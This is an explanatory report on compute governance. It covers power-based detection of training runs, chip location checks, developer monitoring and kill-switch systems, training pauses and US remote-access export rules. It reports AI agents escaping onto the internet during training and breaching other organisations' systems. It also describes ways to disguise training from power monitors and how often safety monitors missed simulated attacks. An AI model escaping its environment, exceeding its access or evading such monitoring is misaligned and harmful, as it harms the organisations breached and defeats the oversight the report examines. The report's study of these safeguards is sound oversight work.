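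A 1% false-alarm rate is still too high for a single five-minute test. There are 288 such periods in a day, so a site that ran only inference would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues combined each day's results instead, which cut false alarms to about one in 1,000 site-days.

They also tested eight ways to hide the rhythm. The best was to vary the amount of work in each step at random. This hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of these runs within a day. In an experiment with a very small model, training this way took 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the training settings.

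These results come from simulated data, because companies keep power readings from large sites secret. The researchers built the inference simulation themselves and have not checked it against real measurements. Some ordinary inference, such as a large batch of tests, might also have a regular rhythm, which would set off the alarm. A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth the rhythm away, and a site might install one anyway to protect the electricity grid.

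The method could also miss some training runs that nobody is trying to hide. It searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, but a run with five-second steps, like the hypothetical one in Epoch AI's calculations, repeats only 0.2 times a second. An auditor could extend the search to slower rhythms. Asynchronous training would be harder to detect, because the chips' power use no longer rises and falls together. Ansari's gap therefore remains for real data centres, where nobody has published a false-positive rate for a site-level power meter.

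### Location checks and signed reports

Chips can also provide evidence, such as their location. To check this, a trusted server sends the chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to sign it with a secret key and send it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × *t* km from the server.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 km and can't be in mainland China. Its operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has copied the chip's key to a machine nearer the server. Slow or indirect network routes also add delay, so a chip may fail the test even if it is where its operator says it is. Timing replies is least useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so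 a server there could confirm that a chip was still in Vietnam only if the reply arrived within about 1.5 milliseconds.

A chip can produce a signed report of its state, known as attestation. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) and signs the result with its own key. The manufacturer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. A valid report is good evidence that the chip is genuine and nobody has altered its firmware, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing or for whom.

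Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service now offers both kinds of evidence. Nvidia described the software as optional when announcing it in December 2025, and said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking or kill switches. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia made the service compulsory on 30 November 2026 for "neoclouds" (specialist AI cloud companies) outside the US. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), a program on each server sends telemetry to Nvidia, which uses it and the communication delay to judge whether the chips are where they should be.

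The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about a third as many as Anthropic alone was renting from SpaceX in July. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that signed checks work on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia hasn't given a deadline or explained exactly how it will establish location in an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties either.

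One weakness is that the company under suspicion installs the program and can unplug the server. If a chip stops reporting, Nvidia at least has a reason to send an inspector, and it also plans physical inspections.

Counting a chip's operations would be more useful for training thresholds, but it is much further off. The H100 already has operation counters, which engineers use to find faults. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest operator, because they were not built to resist tampering. One alternative would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, and they could also enforce a licence that expires. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that getting them into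 enough data centres would take another four years.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify that exported advanced chips have not been diverted to countries such as China. A House committee passed it in March 2026. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

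The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but its decision to require foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account.

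The Chip Security Act may not lead to location checks. The March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Surprise visits would prevent this, and the text does not rule them out.

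Even strict chip tracking would add little to what anyone can see of a frontier run in the United States. The tracking requirement applies to chips in foreign countries, so it wouldn't cover the clusters in Indiana, Tennessee and Texas. It also concerns only a chip's location, so it wouldn't reveal that a company in China was renting a chip in Malaysia.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Developers have good reasons to resist closer monitoring, because a detailed recording made to detect training could help someone steal the model or read private conversations. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from a chip to recover a model's design and even its weights. Other attackers reconstructed users' text from the pattern of which specialised parts of a model were active.

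A provider's view of a training run is a bigger problem if the provider competes with the customer. SpaceXAI might be able to tell from a change in the rhythm of the power draw that its tenant Anthropic had started a large training run. Governments can also demand data that a provider has stored. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that in 2022 the US government used foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Foreign customers who fear such orders may move to providers in countries with weaker oversight.

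One option is to collect only coarse data. Ansari describes a proposal in which the provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at any code or data. An H100 at full speed does about 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour, so 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes at least 28 million chip-hours. A provider could issue a warning at half that figure, which a customer with 100,000 H100s would reach in about six days. The chip-hour totals would reveal almost nothing about a customer's methods, but they would also flag every company that runs a popular chatbot, so the provider would need more information to identify the training runs.

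Another approach is to limit who must disclose information, and when. Heim and colleagues would exempt small customers and normally give regulators only combined, anonymous statistics. The provider would keep the detailed records and hand them over only for an investigation or legal case. This protects most customers but does little for a frontier developer that rents compute from a rival, because the rival still has the records.

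In that case, it would make more sense for an independent auditor to hold the data and tell the regulator only whether the declared and observed work matched. The auditor may not need detailed readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, and the simulated site meter needed only two readings a second. A slow meter on a whole building should reveal far less about a model than a fast probe on one chip, although neither study measured how much secret information the readings still contained.

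A power meter can't show whether a developer trained on prohibited data or ran a required safety test. Confidential computing, which shields a chip's memory from the operator, might eventually let a developer prove such facts without revealing its code. Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that this still needed technical development. They suggested that providers report on customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments instead of to the US government. That wouldn't help with customers in China, whose government the United States would be least willing to rely on.

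## How developers monitor and stop their own training jobs

A developer has information about its training run that a compute provider has to infer, including the code, the data and the model's output. It can also cancel the job through its own scheduler. In 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing got onto the internet without permission, and some of them broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, built a faster way to stop jobs, and twice paused part of its frontier training.

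### Control Room

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it covers every research job that runs a model to produce output, whether for training, evaluation or data processing. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, lists three components: the workload (a researcher's job), the inference engine (a model running on GPUs) and the Control Room service, which records each job and whether it may continue. They work together as follows:

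1. Before a job can use a model as an agent, which takes actions rather than just answering questions, it needs an approved safety case. This is an argument, backed by evidence, that the job is safe to run.
2. When the job starts, its code requests an identifier from Control Room.
3. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to an inference engine along with the request.
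4. The engine asks Control Room whether that job may continue.
5. If the job is still active, the engine produces the output. If a person or a monitoring program has stopped the job, the engine refuses.

A job may use several models on different engines, which may also serve other jobs. A stop applies to the job's identifier, so it cuts that job off from every engine at once without disturbing the other jobs.

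OpenAI put the check in the engines because nearly all research inference passes through a few standard ones. Many teams write and often change their own research code, so a stop command that relied on it could fail because of a bug in one experiment. Someone could still start an engine that skips the check, by accident or on purpose. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that OpenAI continuously searches for such engines with ordinary programs and AI agents.

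A job can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives the instruction to stop it. The delay comes from a cache of recent permissions, which OpenAI needs because of the huge number of requests. An engine can rely on a cached permission for a short time before it has to check again. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second could produce 1,750 more tokens in that time, and 1,000 such agents could produce 1.75 million. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

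If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject all requests until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. An attacker who disabled the service would therefore halt OpenAI's research instead of freeing a job from control. But a fault in this one fairly small service can also idle a very large number of expensive chips. When OpenAI announced the system, this protection already covered all research on frontier models, and the company expected to extend it to other research within days.

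If an engine at a distant rented site loses its connection to Control Room, it can't renew its permissions. Because the system fails closed, the engine's jobs should then stop, even if every chip there is working. But OpenAI can stop a job without the machine owner's help, because the check is part of its own software.

### What a stop leaves running

A stopped job can't get more output from a model, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's process may keep running. A program that an agent has already written and started could therefore continue, and OpenAI would need its sandbox (the isolated environment around the job) to contain it. The process may also keep its chips until the scheduler reclaims them.

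In reinforcement learning, a stop cuts off the supply of new attempts. The chips that update the weights could finish processing the attempts they already had, but would then have nothing to work on. Pretraining doesn't request output from an inference engine, so the check that OpenAI describes would not interrupt it. The company would have to cancel the run through its scheduler. A model in pretraining only predicts text and has no tools, so it has far less opportunity to do harm while the run continues.

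Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT or the other services OpenAI sells. OpenAI says it can already withdraw the models behind them quickly, but hasn't said how quickly. It also hasn't published how often it has used Control Room to stop a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

### From an alert to a decision

The 35 seconds start only when a person or a program orders a stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains how the company expects to reach that decision. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, tool use and the full sequence of events.

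OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system first detects the activity that triggers it. If a job has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the job if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Pausing is a sensible default when staff have only half an hour to understand what an agent has been doing for days.

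This process can take an hour, so Control Room's 35 seconds add only about 1%. The hour doesn't include any time before the monitors notice a problem. The Next Web (2026) reported that people still made the final decision in early September, although OpenAI's goal was fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

A training run on 20 September showed how the process could fail. Its safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did catch the problem. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

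The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run continued five times as long as OpenAI intended.

Control Room fixes part of this problem, because a monitoring program can now order the stop itself and every engine will enforce it. But it would have made little difference in September if the monitor had sent no instruction and staff had still spent two hours deciding what to do. OpenAI's guidelines for safer training, published on 29 September, recommend alerts that page someone and pause the run automatically, and records of agents' activity that are stored where nobody can alter them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training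 AI models safer* reports that the company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

These measures only help if the monitors detect the problem. OpenAI ran its new monitors on records of the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. However, OpenAI had improved its monitoring in response to this incident, so the test is weak evidence of how well the monitors would detect a new kind of problem.

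Anthropic tested its own monitoring by running it ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks the company had designed, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The monitoring caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. It must have caught each of the other 12 between one and nine times, so it caught between 23% and 47% of all attempts. Anthropic published these results with its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer its strongest model. Ordinary misbehaviour may also be easier to spot than attacks designed for a test. Even so, a developer with monitors like these couldn't treat the absence of an alert as good evidence that a run was safe.

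### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's August estimate was that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it checks, although the figure varies a lot between jobs. This is not 20% of all OpenAI's chips, as Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains. For a whole cluster,

monitoring overhead = 20% × share of the cluster's capacity used for monitored inference

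If monitored inference uses 30% of a cluster and monitoring adds 20% to that, monitoring takes another 6% of the cluster, or 6,000 chips out of 100,000. Those chips would cost about $580 million a year at the roughly $11 per chip-hour that Google reportedly pays SpaceX. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed what share of its compute it monitors.

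The overhead depends heavily on the kind of training.

| Job | Share of compute that is monitored inference | Extra compute for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed cluster | 30% | 6% |
| Reinforcement learning, half of it rollouts | 50% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning, four fifths of it rollouts | 80% | 16% |

The last row uses the split from Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run. With that split, a reinforcement-learning run that would otherwise last 90 days would take about 104 if the monitors had to share its chips. Monitoring therefore needs more compute as training shifts towards reinforcement learning, even if the 20% figure stays the same.

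A developer needs to allow for monitoring when it buys capacity. A developer that signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead, as Anthropic usually does, would have bought its capacity for August 2026 between February and August 2025, about a year before OpenAI announced its new monitoring requirements. If it had bought just enough for its training plans, it would have to slow its runs or pay short-term prices for more chips. It would also be tempted to monitor less. Including monitoring in a run's budget from the start makes that temptation weaker.

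A developer also can't postpone monitoring until demand for compute is low, as it can with many experiments, because the monitors must keep up with the training job to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If they fall behind, the developer must either slow the job or let it run unmonitored.

Classifiers that check a model's internal activity need to run alongside the model, so a developer that sends rollouts to a rented site also needs capacity there for the classifiers. The investigators that work from written records could run elsewhere, as long as the records reach them quickly.

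OpenAI limits the cost of monitoring by concentrating on the jobs it considers most dangerous. In August it required the new monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, if the model was at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. For the stronger Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of frontier models with tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

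Other safety work besides monitoring also needs chips. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually trying to break out of its training environments, so that it can find weaknesses before a model in training does. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that this took a vast amount of computing power, though OpenAI gave no figure. A budget that allowed only for the 20% would therefore be too small.

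### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused frontier training twice in 2026, and Anthropic delayed the start of a large pretraining run.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | ChatGPT and the public API | Until 1 October |
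| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, until January |

The August pause followed a restriction that OpenAI imposed right after the July break-in, when it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code and then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety and alignment research first in the queue. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

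The September pause was broader. After stopping the run that had reached the internet, OpenAI paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Ordinary pretraining uses no tools, so it could have continued if "with tool-use" applies to all three activities.

Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI could have resumed the stopped run from a checkpoint, but 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the company chose to start a new run with more alignment training. OpenAI was therefore willing to give up some finished training as well as time. The abandoned run had already penalised the model for this kind of escape.

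Anthropic had also cut back before its November announcement. In September, 北京商报 reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, frozen the configuration of some reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training. The later delay instead applies to a run that hasn't begun. Anthropic said that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the reason was security and alignment work. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

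Neither company has disclosed where the freed compute went. OpenAI's search for weaknesses used a lot of chips, but the company didn't say they came from the paused runs. Anthropic must pay for most of its chips whether or not it uses them, so it has good reason to use them for smaller experiments or to serve customers. A pause in one kind of training may therefore not reduce its total use of compute.

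Delaying one run by six weeks may also have little effect on overall progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks.

The estimate depends on what else happens during those six weeks. Anthropic may start the run with better methods, because smaller-scale research continues, and it will probably have more chips. Its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and if its computing power grows as fast, six weeks adds about 17%. A run planned for 90 days could then take about 77, which would recover 13 of the 42 days. Anthropic's competitors can keep training at full speed. The delay would matter more if they slowed down too, or if Anthropic used the time to fix a problem that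 would otherwise have gone into the new model.

OpenAI has complained that pausing alone puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be cautious without falling behind.

### Outside checks

The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. Outsiders have found weaknesses in developers' other safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. In October, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's own AI agents had also tested services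 that still connected its training environments to the outside, and found flaws in almost all of them.

Both companies have since given outside researchers a more permanent role. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors". OpenAI agrees on a scope with each assessor, and can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

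Assessors inside a company can examine things that power meters and invoices don't show. For example, they could compare the alerts with the times when jobs stopped, or test whether an engine can run without Control Room. But they need permission to look at those records, and OpenAI's assessors can examine only what their agreements cover. The access is also voluntary. The Next Web reported in September that OpenAI had refused to give its incident logs to Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress.

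The US government has also set deadlines for outside auditing. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September, six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired in December will have no common standard to apply for at least part of January. The standards could require a tested way to stop a training job, or a maximum time between an alert and a decision.

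OpenAI wants common standards to make good monitoring a condition of training more capable models. It proposes a series of capability limits, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The developer would first have to show that it can reliably monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has linked this work to the Accord in remarks that appear in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

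The limits would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining methods as well as the size of a run. But it misses abilities that a model gains later from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, and developers' scores are hard to compare. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has published its scores but calculated them on internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

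## What the law requires of those who rent out compute

Most of the safeguards that developers apply to their own jobs are voluntary, but governments can place legal duties on the companies that rent out the chips. The United States has taken two approaches. From 2023 to early 2025 it tried to find out about any developer's large training runs. Since 19 November 2026 it has required a licence when an overseas data centre supplies a lot of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries, almost regardless of what they use it for.

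### Earlier attempts

In October 2023, five months before *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and Janet Egan proposed know-your-customer checks for compute providers. Providers would identify who was behind any customer renting enough compute to train a frontier model, and report high-risk customers to the government. They argued that this could be more precise than controlling chip sales, because a provider can adjust a customer's access at any time.

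President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed the same month, adopted part of the idea. The government then tried to turn it into detailed rules, but none lasted.

| Measure | Who had a duty | What they had to do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Developers training with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and owners of clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | Report training plans, safety tests and the location of clusters | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
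| Commerce proposal (January 2024) | US cloud companies | Identify foreign customers and report those training large models useful for cyberattacks | Not final when Trump revoked the order |
| Commerce proposal (September 2024) | The developers and cluster owners covered by the order | Report every quarter | Not final when Trump revoked the order |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Operators of large clusters | Identify customers who could train a covered model, and be able to shut them down | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |

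In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, tried a different approach. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different limits for different groups of countries, and would have controlled exports of some model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

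The remaining controls were on buying chips. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips in another country.

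### Who needs a licence

The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on the day of publication, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. A seller needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. TPP, or total processing performance, is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power.

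A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The restriction applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that rents chips in Norway is therefore restricted, while a Norwegian company that rents chips in Malaysia ordinarily isn't.

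The rule could still apply to the Norwegian company if it used the chips on behalf of someone else. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to one. Read literally, the rule could require a licence if a Western developer trained its model in an overseas data centre and sold access to a Chinese company.

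The rule still applies after the sale. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the example of a chip that stays in the same overseas data centre while a customer in a restricted country logs in and rents its computing power. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which can require a licence. The operator needs this licence even if another company imported the chips.

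Suppose a server maker wants to sell 10,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan:

1. The seller asks how the operator checks its customers, and whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls any of them.
2. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use. It must resolve the doubt or obtain a licence.
3. If the answers raise no concerns, the seller can ship the chips without a licence. It must tell the operator that BIS has to authorise any later change to a restricted use.
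4. A year later, a Chinese company's subsidiary asks to rent 1,000 of the chips. The operator now needs its own licence before it can supply them.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

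With 16-bit numbers, the speed halves and the bit length doubles, so the TPP is almost the same. The "aggregate TPP" of a group of chips is the sum of their TPPs. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculated how much hardware it takes to pass the threshold.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
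| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Unlike the EU and state training thresholds, this is a capacity threshold, which depends on how much computing power a customer can reach. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would do

758 × (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second

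A restricted customer can trigger the US rule with far too few chips to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Those chips would take about 386 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and more than ten years to reach the states' threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

The two kinds of threshold can also give opposite results. A customer using 757 H100s for two years could train a model with 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, nearly twice the EU threshold, without exceeding 12 million TPP. A customer renting 100,000 H100s for one day would have more than 130 times the permitted capacity, but could do only 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

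A capacity threshold is much easier for a provider to apply, because the provider can count the chips in an order before the customer starts work, without estimating utilisation or finding out whether the job is training or inference.

Earlier US measures had higher thresholds. The cluster threshold in Biden's order equalled about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold, although it counted shipments rather than access. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Five racks of B200s would exceed the new threshold and need well under one megawatt.

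Splitting a customer's chips between sites doesn't necessarily keep an operator below the threshold, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. If an operator gives a Chinese company 400 H100s at each of two sites, each site provides 6.3 million TPP, but together they provide 12.7 million. Whether the customer needs a licensed provider would depend on how closely the sites work together.

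Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers. The threshold seems to apply to the combined access of all restricted companies at a site. If so, two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each at the same site would together exceed it.

### An older control with a different test

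BIS maintains that the 2023 control already covered some rentals. That control applies to chips exported "for an entity" based in a restricted country. BIS says this includes cases where a restricted company bought the chips indirectly or was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the data centre's total compute.

The older 50% test and the new 12 million TPP threshold cover different customers. If a Chinese company uses 600 of the 1,000 H100s at a small data centre, it has access to only 9.5 million TPP, but the 50% test could apply because it uses 60% of the compute. If it uses 1,000 of the 100,000 H100s at a large site, it exceeds the 12 million threshold with only 1% of the compute.

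An operator therefore has to monitor both the amount and the share of its compute that restricted customers use. The share can change even if those customers rent nothing more. For example, if another tenant leaves the small data centre and the operator removes the chips that tenant used, a Chinese customer's share could rise above half.

### Checking customers and keeping records

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so sellers can't protect themselves by failing to ask. They must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. National Law Review (2026) adds that BIS expects them to keep records of those checks.

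Sellers must check who owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly, as well as where it is headquartered. BIS wants to stop restricted companies from avoiding the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary. This makes the ownership test less clear in borderline cases. For example, a Singaporean company controlled by a Chinese investor may have no parent company in China, but Holland & Knight interprets the rule's guidance as requiring sellers to consider control as well as ownership.

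BIS can also notify a company that it needs a licence for particular items or customers because of an unacceptable risk. This lets BIS act on its own intelligence when a customer's paperwork shows no problems.

A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) already allowed exports of certain chips to China on the condition, among others, that the recipient use rigorous checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule makes similar checks important to a much larger group of data centres, including those in allied countries that have never had a Chinese customer.

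### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centres that were already supplying a significant amount of compute to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, although A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP.

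The consequences of missing the deadline are also unclear. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would lift. Missing the deadline is still a serious risk for a data centre that expects to buy more American chips.

BIS will decide applications under the new control case by case. It presumes it will refuse applications to sell most advanced chips to Chinese companies, so the new policy is more lenient on paper. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to rent chips it couldn't buy. However, BIS has not committed to approving such rentals, and the case-by-case policy gives an operator little idea of its chances.

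The rule exempts compute that a restricted company uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The system can't generate new text, images, audio, video or software, and the provider or seller relying on the exemption must report the arrangement.

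The word "only" makes this exemption hard to use. If a Chinese retailer ran recommendations during the day and trained a language model on the same chips at night, it would not qualify. An operator would have to trust the customer or monitor its work, and available methods for classifying jobs from outside are not reliable enough to guarantee that a job only makes recommendations.

### The five-country rule

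BIS has added a separate licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it believes they are more likely to be diverted. This requirement depends on the destination, so a data centre in Malaysia may need a licence to receive the chips even if all its customers are Malaysian. BIS can add more countries.

Recipients don't need this licence if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States. But the supplier must send BIS monthly reports that name the parties and the destination, and list each product's model, quantity, TPP and transfer date. So BIS will know roughly how much computing power American companies are adding in these countries, but not what they use it for.

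An American company with a data centre in Malaysia can receive chips there without the five-country licence, but under the rule on remote access it needs a licence to give a Chinese company access to 1,000 H100s.

BIS is also prepared to penalise countries that tolerate evasion. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export-control status as possible consequences.

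### The dispute over legal authority

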